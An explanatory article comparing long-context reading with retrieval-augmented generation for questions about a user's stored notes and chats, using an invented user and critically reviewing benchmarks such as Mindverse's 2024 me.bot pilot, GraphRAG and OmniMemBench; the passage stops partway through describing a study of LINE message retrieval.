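# Long-context language models and retrieval-augmented generation on questions about a user's history

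## Two ways to give a language model a user's history

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training gives it general knowledge but no information about a particular user. A personal assistant built on such a model therefore needs access to the user history, which consists of stored notes, earlier chats, messages and activity records. Developers have two main ways to provide it. With full context, they put the whole history into the model's input along with each question. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), they search the history first and give the model only the entries that the search returns. Which method produces better answers depends a good deal on the question.

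Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, and it has to hold the developer's instructions, the history and the question. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the usual window of the strongest models at about 256,000 tokens or more. Models that can process 100,000 tokens or more are called long-context models.

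### One question, two routes

Tomasz, an invented user, has kept notes and talked to an assistant for three years. His history holds 4,000 entries of about 50 tokens each, or about 200,000 tokens in total. One entry, from a January evening, reads: "No hot water again. Marek from Hallam Heating came at six and replaced the pump." Tomasz now asks who repaired the boiler.

Under full context, the assistant's software copies all 4,000 entries into the prompt, usually in date order, adds the question at the end and sends everything to the model, which reads it in one pass. For each token of its answer, the model uses a mechanism called attention to compute a weight for every earlier token, and the January entry has to get enough of that weight in competition with 3,999 others. There is no search step that could miss the entry, but the history has to fit in the model's context window. A history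 of 200,000 tokens fits in a window of 256,000 but not in one of 128,000.

RAG starts work before Tomasz asks anything. The software splits the history into entries, or into chunks of fixed length where the text has no natural divisions, and builds an index over them. A keyword index records which words occur in which entry. The classic scoring rule for it, BM25, ranks entries by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. For the other common kind of index, a second model turns each entry into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that stands for the entry's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the software scores each entry *e* against the question *q* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

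$$\cos(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 with the January entry at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with a note about swimming at (−0.6, 0.8). A keyword search would have done badly here because the January entry contains neither "boiler" nor "repaired". The software then sorts the entries by score and keeps the top k, a number fixed in advance, and the model answers from those alone. With k set to 5, the model reads about 250 of Tomasz's 200,000 tokens, which takes much less computation per question, but it doesn't receive the January entry if that entry ranks sixth.

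### Local and global questions

The boiler question is a local question, meaning that one identifiable entry answers it. Tomasz could also ask how many times he went swimming last year. Suppose 37 entries mention a swim. Each is easy to find, but a top-5 search returns at most five of them, so its evidence recall (the share of the needed entries that the search returned) is 14 percent at best. Or he could ask whether he would enjoy a camping trip with his sister in August. No entry contains the answer, though dozens are relevant, from his bad back to the festival he left a day early. He could also paste in ten book titles, none of which his history mentions, and ask which one he would like best. The search can use only the titles, and for a novel with "harbour" in its name it will return the note about lunch at the harbour. Answering the question requires knowing Tomasz's taste, which shows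 in remarks about films, people and boredom scattered over three years.

The count, the prediction and the book choice are all global questions, whose answers depend on many entries or on an overall picture of the user. They are global to different degrees. A search with a large enough k could retrieve all 37 swims, but k would have to cover the whole history to reliably retrieve the entries that show Tomasz's taste in books, because the question doesn't resemble those entries.

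The wording comes from *From Local to Global* (2024), a paper by Edge, Trinh and colleagues at Microsoft. They argued that ordinary RAG works when a small set of records holds the answer and fails on "global questions directed at an entire text corpus", such as a request for the main themes of a dataset. Answering such a question requires a summary, which a search for the most similar passages does not produce. Edge and colleagues had document collections in mind. When the distinction is applied to a person, such as Tomasz, a global question can be about what he will do or like as well as what his notes contain.

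### What the document comparisons found

Most of the early evidence also concerns documents. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, Zhuowan Li, Cheng Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on nine sets of questions about texts such as Wikipedia passages, research papers, meeting transcripts and novels. For RAG, they split each text into 300-word chunks and retrieved the five closest to the question by cosine similarity. Averaged over the nine sets, on a 100-point scale that mixes several measures, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.7 with full context and 37.3 with RAG, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48.7 and 32.6. Retrieving more chunks closed most of the gap, but 50 chunks contained 95 percent as many tokens as the full text.

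To find out why retrieval performed worse, the researchers let the model reply "unanswerable" when the five chunks were not enough. They read some of these cases by hand and identified four typical reasons, then had Gemini sort the remaining cases by reason.

| Kind of question | Why the search fails | Example from the documents | A similar question from Tomasz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | The second search needs the result of the first | "What nationality is the performer of song You Can?" | Where does the man who replaced the pump live? |
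| General | The question gives the search little to match | "What did the group think about Dave leaving?" | How have I been feeling about work? |
| Long and complex | One vector has to stand for too many things | A question that runs through a football team, a match, the opposing coach and his team's stadium | What did the physio my sister found after my fall in the Tatras say about stretching? |
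| Implicit | The text never states the answer | "What caused the shadow behind Koerber's ship?" | Why did I stop seeing Piotr? |

Multi-step failures were the most common kind in the Wikipedia sets, which are designed to test multi-step questions. Implicit failures were the most common in long stories, and general ones in meeting transcripts. These categories don't match the distinction between local and global questions. A multi-step question may depend on only two entries, which makes it local, but a single search can still miss the second. The analysis also leaves out cases where the model answered wrongly from the wrong chunks without detecting that anything was missing.

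RAG can fail even on a simple question about one passage if the question uses different words from the text. In one test, researchers hid a sentence with a passkey in irrelevant text. When they asked for "the passkey", RAG was right 80 percent of the time and full context 65 percent. When they asked for the "special token" hidden in the text, RAG fell to 5 percent and full context scored 69 percent.

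These results are for 2024 models and a single round of search, and two comparisons from 2025 complicate them. In *LaRA*, Kuan Li, Liwen Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that in some earlier tests, when a text was too long for the model's window, testers often cut out its middle, which sometimes removed the answer. They instead split such texts into pieces that fit and had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, vote across the pieces. On one multiple-choice set, its accuracy rose from 67.7 to 87.9 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for GPT-4o on the truncated text.

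Their own benchmark has 2,326 questions about novels, academic papers and financial statements, all short enough to fit in the models' context windows. On average across 11 models, full context led by 2.4 points on texts of about 32,000 tokens, and RAG led by 3.7 on texts of about 128,000. Nearly all of RAG's lead on the longer texts came from one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which got 15 percent with full context and 53 percent with RAG. Without it, RAG's lead shrinks to 0.2 points, and the three strongest models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did seven to ten points better with full context. The gaps were larger on some types of question. Full context led by 14 to 15 points on questions that compare two parts of a text, partly because such questions often describe one part and leave the other vague. RAG led by 10 points at the shorter length and 22 at the longer on questions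 that the model should decline because the text does not answer them.

Xinze Li, Yixin Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, first removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without any document. On the remaining 13,628, full context got 56.3 percent right and RAG got 49.0 percent, and almost a tenth of the questions were answered correctly only with RAG. They also reported that RAG did comparatively well on dialogue, and suggested that this is because conversations are already divided into turns, which suits search. That explanation is plausible for a history made largely of chats, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one set of 158 questions, of which RAG got 38 exactly right and full context 14. Under a looser score that gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer, full context did better on 65 and RAG on 58. The texts averaged about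 3,000 words, a small fraction of what Tomasz has stored.

Later work such as *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) chooses a method for each question. None of these comparisons used one person's accumulated history, but a 2024 pilot with a single user of the assistant me.bot did.

### Why a large window is not enough

A model that accepts 200,000 tokens may still use them poorly. The best-known problem is position. Researchers found in 2023 that models did worse when the relevant document was in the middle of the input than at either end, an effect they named "lost in the middle". For GPT-3.5, the loss could exceed 20 points. The effect has since shrunk a great deal. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Yining Li, Huayang Li and colleagues (2026) moved the one useful document through five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points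 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and models that write out long reasoning before answering had even smaller gaps. However, 20 documents make a short input compared with a user's history.

The position of a target in the context still affects accuracy when the surrounding text resembles it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among other, unsolved problems. Four recent models scored 16 to 56 points lower when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end. However, an assistant normally places the user's question last, and in shorter tests of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought accuracy back to within four points. The result is therefore weaker evidence against giving a model the full context than the size of the drops suggests.

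Distraction probably matters more for a personal history. Attention divides a fixed total of weight among all the tokens in the prompt. If the evidence has the raw score *s* and the other tokens have the scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the evidence receives this share:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\exp(s)}{\exp(s)+\exp(r_1)+\dots+\exp(r_n)}$$

Thousands of unrelated tokens with low scores barely change the sum in the denominator, while a few sentences that closely resemble the evidence can halve its share of attention. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this with statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." On one small model, accuracy stayed at 96 percent or better with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Replacing the filler with statements of the same form cut accuracy to between 11 and 21 percent, and most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a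 different code. A user's history often contains competing statements like these. Tomasz has had two dentists and three phone numbers, and his notes record each of them as current.

Liu's retrieval tests used only models of up to 3 billion parameters, and there is some evidence that length itself does harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) found that accuracy fell as inputs grew, even when the evidence was right next to the question and the added tokens were blank or hidden from attention. Liu reproduced the loss on exam questions. In the retrieval task, though, hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower it, which suggests that the hiding itself disrupts the model. Length may still hurt reasoning, but for looking up a fact, the case for competition as the cause is stronger.

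As a result, a model's effective length, the length up to which it still does a given task well, can be shorter than its advertised length. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Extending the scored range from 128,000 tokens to the full million lowered the overall score by 24.3 percent on average, by 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5 percent for the worst model. Some of the larger drops reflect smaller context windows, since the testers cut the middle out of any text that did not fit. Effective length also varies by task within one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt stayed at 98. In *LEAPS* (2026), models with similar recall differed in how well they kept track of things that change. This ability, which an assistant needs when a user moves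 house or changes jobs, declined as inputs grew towards 512,000 tokens.

### Memory systems

RAG as described so far is raw-history retrieval, meaning it searches the user's original words. A memory system first has a language model rewrite the history into facts, summaries or linked notes, then searches the rewritten version. The GraphRAG software of Edge and colleagues does something close to this with documents. A model extracts people, places, organisations and their relationships from each chunk. The software joins these into a network, divides it into clusters of closely connected items, and has the model summarise each cluster, then summarise those summaries. To answer a global question, the model drafts a partial answer from each group of summaries and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100, and the software combines the most useful drafts into a final answer. On collections of around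 a million tokens, another language model judged these answers more comprehensive and diverse than those of ordinary RAG.

Summaries also helped in the 2025 comparison by Xinze Li and colleagues. Their best search method, RAPTOR, searches both the original chunks and layers of summaries written in advance. In a preliminary round, 38.5 percent of answers were correct with RAPTOR, against 20 to 22 percent with plain chunk searches. The RAG that came within about seven points of full context used RAPTOR, so it already worked partly like a memory system.

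For Tomasz, a stored summary such as "prefers short, dry novels and gives up on long ones" would help answer the book question more than any five of his entries. But the model writes its summaries before he asks his questions. If it condensed the January entry to "had the heating repaired", a later search could find Marek's name only if the software also kept the original.

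## The 2024 study of one me.bot user

The idea that retrieval suits local questions about a personal history and full context suits global ones goes back to a small pilot in *AI-native Memory* (Shang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The pilot used the notes of a single user of me.bot, an assistant that stores a person's notes and chats and that its maker, Mindverse AI, calls a "second me". The paper first came out in June 2024, but the notes run into July, so the pilot must belong to a later version. The current version dates from August.

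The researchers, who work for Mindverse, mainly wanted to argue that an assistant needs something other than the two routes they compared. They liken a language model to a computer's processor and its context window to working memory, which starts empty with every question. Under full context, the model therefore has to work everything out from scratch each time. They would rather have software draw the important conclusions once and store them, as a computer stores files on a disk.

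Their design has three layers. The lowest is the raw history, which ordinary RAG can search. The second corresponds to a memory system and holds conclusions in plain language, such as a short biography, topics of interest, preferences and the people the user mentions. The third is a small language model trained on one person's history, which they call a large personal model. The pilot compared such a model with both usual approaches, and the finding about local and global questions was a by-product of that comparison.

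### One person, sixty questions

The history contained 538 notes from April to July 2024. The team wrote 60 test questions, 15 each in the categories Memory, Understand, Predict and Recommend. In a later paper, Mindverse researchers described these tasks as retrieving knowledge, understanding concepts, predicting behaviour and recommending items. For Tomasz, a Memory question would be who replaced the pump, and a Recommend question would be which of ten novels he would like best. Memory questions are local and the rest count as global, although some questions about what a person thinks may depend on two or three notes.

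GPT-4o was the LLM judge and scored the answers out of 5. The team compared its scores with human scores on 240 samples and found a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That is good agreement, but GPT-4o's scores could still be slightly biased toward one method's style of answer.

### Full context and RAG++

The team gave the notes directly to two general models. GPT-4o could take only 128,000 tokens, so the team had to shorten the history. If they cut it at that limit, the 538 notes averaged at least 238 tokens, several times the length of Tomasz's. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted at least a million tokens, which should have been enough for everything one person wrote down in four months.

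RAG++ is a strengthened version of ordinary RAG. GPT-4o was one of the models that wrote its answers, so the two approaches can be compared using the same model.

### GraphRAG, local and global

The team also ran both search modes of GraphRAG, the software of Edge and colleagues. Both depend on a network, or graph, that a language model extracts from the text in advance. Tomasz's January entry would yield Marek, Hallam Heating (with the description "a firm that replaced a pump") and a link between them. When the same name appears in several chunks, the software merges the mentions into one node and has the model condense the descriptions. A link gets a higher weight if the same relationship appears several times. The software only merges names that match exactly, so "Marek" and "the heating man" remain separate nodes. Edge and colleagues consider this a minor problem because duplicates usually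 end up in the same cluster.

The software finds the clusters with the Leiden algorithm, then applies it again inside each cluster until none can be divided further. To get a report on each of the smallest clusters, the software gives the model the links between the best-connected nodes first, then adds more material until the context window is full. When the material for a larger cluster is too long to fit, the software replaces the descriptions with the shorter reports on the smaller clusters inside it.

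Global search combines partial answers from all the reports at one chosen level, so the amount of text it processes depends heavily on the level. For a collection of podcast transcripts of about a million tokens, Edge and colleagues had 34 reports totaling 26,657 tokens at the top of the hierarchy and 1,310 reports totaling 746,100 tokens at the bottom.

Local search starts from the nodes for the entities whose meaning is closest to the question, according to *Local Search*, a page of Microsoft's documentation for the software. It collects their neighbours and relationships, the reports on their clusters, and the passages of original text that mention them, then ranks and filters all this to fit one prompt. If Tomasz asks about the boiler, the description of Hallam Heating could lead the software to the January entry even when that entry ranks too low in an ordinary search to be retrieved.

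On 125 broad questions about each of two document collections, an LLM judge found GraphRAG's global answers more comprehensive than those of ordinary RAG in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons. Edge and colleagues also tried the same procedure without the graph, feeding the source text itself to the model in batches. Answers from both methods contained between 31 and 33 distinct factual claims on average, compared with 25 to 27 for ordinary RAG. Most of the gain therefore probably came from covering the whole collection, with the summaries reducing the computation needed. In that sense, global search is closer to full context spread over many prompts than to retrieval.

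Even the size of that gain is uncertain. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) had an LLM judge compare two sets of answers from the same GraphRAG method, and the set that came first in the prompt was much more likely to win. The judge also favoured longer answers, and its verdict could change from one run to the next. Edge and colleagues averaged five runs per comparison, which addresses only the last problem. Their count of claims supports their own judge's verdict, but longer answers naturally contain more claims, and they did not measure how many were invented.

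Global search does less well in tests with reference answers. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, using the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write all the answers.

| Test (scores in percent) | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG, local search | GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by one passage | 64.8 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Questions that combine passages from Wikipedia | 60.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 |
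| Questions about the order of events in news articles | 30.7 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| Questions that the articles do not answer | 96.0 | 80.1 | 19.3 |

Ordinary RAG and local search perform similarly on the first two rows, and both kinds of GraphRAG are much better than ordinary RAG at putting news events in order. The last row is worrying for a personal assistant, because global search rarely said that the notes didn't contain the answer. If Tomasz asks which dentist he saw in Lisbon and he has never been to one there, the assistant should tell him that his notes don't mention it.

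### The personal model

Mindverse's own entry was a model with 7 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned on this user's history, which means that they continued its training on new examples. Training a complete model for every customer would be expensive, so Shang and colleagues favour a shortcut called LoRA. It leaves each large matrix of weights *W* as it is and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is a correction:

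$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* and *A* only 16 numbers wide, the correction takes about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. The company can keep one copy of *W* for everybody and a small correction for each user. Because the history is stored in the weights, the model does not need to reread all of it for each question. Shang and colleagues list several problems with this approach. A new user has too little data to train on, training on new notes can erase what the model learned from old ones, and the model has to learn that a new fact replaces an outdated one.

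One person's notes also provide little training data. In a post promoting the method, Me.bot says its software generates additional examples from the notes, including some about relationships, some about time and some meant to improve prediction, and that a larger "teacher" model filters the results. The company also says it divided a personal model's abilities into memory, understanding, prediction and recommendation "to better train and evaluate" it. If the pilot's model went through this process, it was trained on the four kinds of task on which the team then tested it. GPT-4o and Gemini had no such training.

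### The scores and the authors' explanations

The personal model had the best overall result, which Me.bot presented as proof of its approach. The comparison among the other methods is the important one for choosing between searching and reading everything.

| Method | Recommend | Average of the four categories, as published | Average with five omitted questions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shortened notes | 3.20 | 3.425 | about 3.17 |
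| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all notes | 4.07 to 4.20 | 3.400 | 3.400 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 3.33 to 3.60 | 3.283 | 3.283 |

The ranges under Recommend cover all the Gemini runs in the one case and all the RAG variants, including RAG++, in the other.

Shang and colleagues concluded that RAG is better for local questions and a long context is better for global ones. They wrote that RAG++ suffered on Memory questions because the search also returned irrelevant text, which misled the model. On Recommend questions, they wrote, the search had nothing to match, because such questions name things that don't occur in the user's history. This second explanation is convincing as an account of how search works, and it describes the same difficulty as the example of Tomasz's ten novels. The first fits their conclusion less well, since it describes a weakness of retrieval on the questions for which retrieval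 is supposed to be better.

### Does the table support the claim?

GPT-4o did not do better on global questions with the notes in its prompt than with the passages that RAG++ found, as it should have if full context is better for such questions. On Recommend, it scored 3.20 with the notes, below every RAG variant. In each of the three global categories, its total scores with the notes and with RAG++ differ by only 1 to 3 rating points over 15 questions, so changing one answer's mark from 2 to 5 would be enough to cancel the largest difference.

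The judge's errors alone could produce gaps of this size. With a correlation of 0.90, the part of the human mark that the judge's mark doesn't predict has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1-0.90^2}\approx 0.44$$

times that of the human marks. Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation of one point and the judge's errors are independent. Comparing two methods on 15 questions involves 30 marks, so the error in the difference between their totals is about 0.44 × √30, or 2.4 points. This calculation ignores the further uncertainty that comes from having only 15 questions per category, all about one person.

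Gemini produced the only large difference on a global category, scoring 61 to 63 points on Recommend against 48 for GPT-4o with its shortened notes. Judge error is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 to 15 points, but both models were reading notes from the prompt, so the gap is better evidence about the models than about the route. The shortening may account for part of it, since a person's taste shows in scattered remarks and some would have been lost. However, RAG++ scored slightly higher with GPT-4o as the writer and only the passages its search returned, so it is doubtful that GPT-4o got much out of the extra notes. Both models' scores may also depend heavily on general knowledge. A model can recommend a sensible novel to a stranger, and none of the methods in the pilot answered without the history, so there is no baseline to subtract.

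Gemini's lead on Recommend also accounts for all of its advantage in the averages. It scored 7 points more than GraphRAG's local search over all 60 questions, and 7 to 13 points more on Recommend alone. In the other three categories combined, local search did at least as well.

In the runs with shortened notes, the team left out five of the 15 Memory questions, presumably because the shortening had removed the notes that answer them. GPT-4o's published average therefore includes only ten Memory questions, while the RAG methods had to answer all 15. A footnote to the table gives the five as zeros, and counting them lowers GPT-4o's average by about 0.26. Memory makes up a quarter of the average, and the five zeros reduce the Memory score by a third, so the drop is one twelfth of the original Memory score. That score must have been about 3.1, and it falls to about 2.1 over all 15 questions.

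The score without the five omitted questions measures how well GPT-4o handles notes it can see. But a comparison of the two routes should include those questions, because a good score on the notes that fit doesn't help Tomasz get an answer about an old repair. With the five restored, GPT-4o drops from first place in the table above to last, while Gemini, which had no omitted questions, keeps its 3.400.

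Shang and colleagues give the rating scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another. If the lowest mark was 1, the missing answers should count as ones, which brings GPT-4o's average to 3.25. That is still below local search's 3.283, but only by two rating points over 60 questions, which is no real difference. The paper also contradicts itself about whether Gemini received all the notes. If Gemini did not, its high marks on Recommend cannot come from having read the entire history.

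The claim may still be right, but the pilot is too small to establish it, and its one large effect is too closely tied to one model. Later tests with more people and more questions have examined the claim for summaries and counts, and separately for recommendations. All the models in the pilot have long been superseded, so its scores don't show what an assistant can do now.

Another reason for caution is that employees of the company whose product won designed the questions, ran the competing methods and reported the scores. This commercial interest is most relevant to the personal model's first place. It is less relevant to the comparison between full context and RAG, although the company did benefit from a result in which both had a clear weakness. Me.bot also wrote that the comparison was based on "some volunteer users", but the table is based on only one.

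### Reasoning in a haystack

Shang and colleagues used another experiment in the same paper to argue that long context windows are not enough. The usual test is to hide one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask the model for it. They made the test harder by also requiring some reasoning. They joined the notes and chats of eight me.bot users in date order into eight haystacks, and wrote six questions, each with its own needles and a reference answer.

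One question asks for the user's food likes and dislikes. The needles include a remark about not enjoying butter, a request to avoid spicy food, and questions about cooking a medium-rare steak and a mushroom risotto. Two others are decoys about Emmy, who loves fried chicken, and Alice, who prefers butter to bacon. The model has to find the needles, ignore the decoys, and infer that someone who asks for a risotto recipe likes risotto. In some runs the researchers spread the needles evenly through the haystack, and in others they put them all together, 40 or 60 percent of the way in.

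GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10 against the references. Scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo fell as the haystack grew and as the question required more steps of reasoning, and both models did worse when the needles were spread out. This is a reasonable finding about 2024 models, and the set-up is closer to a real assistant's work than most haystack tests were at the time. But the paper goes too far in concluding that finding information in a long context and reasoning about it at once is "nearly impossible", since GPT-4o averaged about 3.7 out of 5 on the pilot's Understand and Predict questions with as much of the history as would fit in its prompt. The test also had only six questions, and all three models came from OpenAI, so it left out Gemini, which had handled long prompts best in the pilot. The researchers did not run RAG on the same questions, so the test cannot show that searching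 would have done better.

### Second Me

In March 2025, Mindverse published a successor to the personal model, called Second Me. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI-native Memory 2.0* that the earlier model had outperformed both RAG and long-context models, but they did not repeat the comparison. They reported scores only for versions of Second Me, which they built by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

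The experiment compared ways of training Second Me. A stronger model wrote training answers in three styles, which differed in how strictly it had to set out its reasoning, and the team fine-tuned one version of Second Me on each style. The team then tried an extra round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. On questions that the user asks about himself, the strictest style scored 0.91 out of 1 and the loosest 0.86, and the extra round raised these scores to 0.96 and 0.90. When someone else asked about the user, the best score was 0.76.

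These results, like those of the 2024 pilot, come from one person, here a member of the company's staff with 132 notes and 62 to-do items. The software produced nearly 7,000 training examples from this small history. It also generated the test questions by much the same process, though the team kept them separate from the training set. A high score therefore shows that the model learned what the process teaches, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would answer the staff member's own questions.

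The practice answers give some idea of what the strictest style rewards. In reply to "When you think of me, what do you see?", the loosest style produced a fairly ordinary compliment about wisdom and passion, while the strictest produced a vision of "countless quantum glows weaving through the dark canvas". Wei and colleagues also noticed that their LLM judge preferred longer answers, especially when marking completeness and empathy, and rewrote its instructions to penalise long answers that contained errors. The judge in the 2024 pilot may have had the same preference, which could affect scores most on Recommend questions because they have no single correct answer.

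## Questions about the whole history: summaries, counts and averages

The me.bot pilot used 60 questions about one person. *OmniMemBench* (2026), a test released in November by researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other institutions, can be used to compare searching and reading on 1,453 questions about 57 invented people. The results support the pilot's claim clearly for summaries but less clearly for other global questions.

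Gemini models wrote the material. Each person has a life story and about 40 conversations with an assistant, which include real photographs, sound recordings and video clips. Each history is roughly 128,000 tokens long. For simple RAG, the software replaced each picture or recording with a written caption, embedded every turn of conversation and retrieved the ten turns closest to the question. For full context, the model received all the conversations with the original media. An LLM judge, GLM-5.2, gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points, except for summaries, which were scored by the share of six to ten reference points they covered.

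Gemini 3.1 Pro with full context scored 0.750 overall, and simple RAG scored 0.594. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, wrote the RAG answers, and it scored 0.698 when given the full context. About a third of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and RAG therefore comes from the difference between the two models, and the remaining third-decimal-rounded gap of about 0.10 comes from the difference between reading the whole history and searching it.

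| Type of question (scores from 0 to 1) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full context | Gemini 3 Flash, full context | Gemini 3 Flash, simple RAG | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.980 | 0.698 |
| Several facts combined | 0.767 | 0.721 | 0.576 | 0.329 |
| Order in time | 0.753 | 0.670 | 0.523 | 0.469 |
| Cause and effect | 0.828 | 0.796 | 0.680 | 0.611 |
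| A question with a false premise | 0.907 | 0.902 | 0.945 | 0.644 |
| A question the history cannot answer | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.481 | 0.342 |
| A fact that changed over time | 0.607 | 0.555 | 0.310 | 0.229 |
| A summary | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.205 | 0.506 |
| All questions | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.594 | 0.473 |

Captions may explain much of RAG's lead on single facts. Almost every question outside the summaries depends on one photograph, recording or clip. With RAG, the model received a description of it, while the full-context models received the original. The researchers also tested four other methods with both captions and original media, and those methods scored 0.22 to 0.30 lower on single facts with the original media. Some of that loss came from searches that failed to match a written question to a picture, but the total loss is larger than the 0.16 to 0.20 by which the two Gemini models trailed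 RAG.

The summary questions hardly have this problem, because the text of the conversations contains most of the information needed to answer them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.585 on summaries even when the researchers removed all the media. Reading the whole history also beat RAG on summaries for every model they tried. The two weaker models, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, scored below RAG overall, at 0.473 and 0.400, but on summaries they scored 0.506 and 0.317 against RAG's 0.205.

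On questions about facts that changed over time, both Gemini models did much better than RAG, and both Qwen models did worse. If Tomasz asks which dentist he goes to now, a search that ignores dates can easily return the old dentist and miss the new one. A model that reads everything sees both but still has to notice which came later, and the Qwen models often got such questions wrong.

Part of RAG's deficit comes from returning only ten entries. In a separate run, simple RAG gained 0.157 overall when the number of entries returned (k) rose from 5 to 20, but more than half of that gain came between 5 and 10. Going from 10 to 20 would therefore add less than 0.08, not quite enough to close the gap of 0.10.

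Two features of the test favour full context. First, conversations that contain evidence for some question make up 58 percent of the text, far more than in a real history, where most entries have nothing to do with any question the user will ask. Second, the researchers ran the full-context models in the table only on the short histories. They also stretched some histories to a million tokens with unrelated conversations, which cut the share of evidence conversations to 9 percent, and simple RAG's score fell by only 0.017. Whether the full-context models' scores would fall as little was not tested.

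The results may also be biased toward Gemini models, which wrote the questions and got the best scores. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 rebuild ten of the people and write 397 new questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.570 with full context and 0.467 with RAG, again a gap of 0.10. All the conversations are still synthetic, though, and real ones are messier.

None of the five memory systems in *OmniMemBench* beat simple RAG on summaries, although they condense the history in advance. On the full set of 2,719 questions, the best, AUGUSTUS, scored 0.162 on summaries, while simple RAG scored 0.210. Generative Agents, which periodically writes general reflections on what it has stored, scored 0.041. Using a larger model to build the memory changed overall scores by 0.016 at most. These systems still return only a few entries per question, and rewriting the history into entries may already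 have dropped points that the summary needs.

### Similar results on documents and novels

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) found a similar split with MemoryAgentBench, the test they introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They fed each system long texts piece by piece, as if a user were supplying them over time, and then asked questions. The "accurate retrieval" tasks require finding particular facts or events in collections of documents, long dialogues and novels. The "long-range understanding" tasks require writing a 1,000- to 1,200-word summary of a novel or solving puzzles in detective stories.

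All the search methods used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o-mini reading the full text. On accurate retrieval, it averaged 49.2 percent with full context and 60.5 percent with BM25 keyword search. Three of the four embedding searches scored about 54 or 55 percent. On long-range understanding, full context scored 46.2, compared with 35.6 for BM25 and 37.3 for the best embedding search.

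Truncation explains the gap on accurate retrieval more simply than poor reading does. GPT-4o-mini can take 128,000 tokens, and the texts in that category averaged between 197,000 and 534,000. The software dropped the oldest part of texts that were too long, so the model often never received the answer, even under "full context". GPT-5-mini, with a window of 400,000 tokens, averaged 74.4 on the same tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini, with a window of a million, averaged 71.8. Both scores are higher than that of any search method with GPT-4o-mini, though the models may also differ in ways other than window size.

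Hu and colleagues also tested BM25 search with two models whose context windows could hold the full text. On questions about the order of events in novels, GPT-4.1-mini did better with the full text (82.6 against 76.4) and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with search (70.8 against 67.2). On summaries of novels, both did better with the full text, GPT-4.1-mini by 22.5 points and Gemini by 5. This is consistent with the finding in *OmniMemBench* that the advantage of reading the full text is most reliable for summaries. But these results may not carry over to Tomasz's 4,000 entries, which, unlike a novel, have no single plot arranged for readers to follow.

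### Why a search misses part of the evidence

A search can be very good at finding any one entry and still fail on a question that needs many. Suppose a question needs *m* entries, and the search finds each one with probability *r*, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all of them is

$$P(\text{all found}) = r^m$$

With r = 0.9, the search finds a single entry nine times out of ten. It finds both of two entries with probability 0.81, all of ten with probability 0.35, and all 37 of Tomasz's swims with probability 0.02. It would need an r of about 0.98 to have an even chance of finding every swim.

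The formula is a simplification. Similar entries tend to get similar scores, so a search often finds or misses them together, which makes a complete result more likely than r^m. But the result can never be complete when k is smaller than m.

The formula also matters only when the answer needs every entry. On average, the search still returns a share r of the entries. Nine out of ten remarks probably give much the same picture of how Tomasz feels about work as all ten, but finding 33 out of 37 swims gives the wrong count.

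Hattori (2026), in *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, measured how often a search finds the evidence in one person's real messages. Hattori divided 358,896 messages from LINE, a Japanese messaging app, into 22,329 chunks of up to 42 consecutive messages. For each of 100 questions, Hattori marked the chunks that support the answer, then measured what share of them appeared in the top five results. The search combined BM25 with embeddings and represented each chunk by a model-written summary joined to an excerpt of the original messages.

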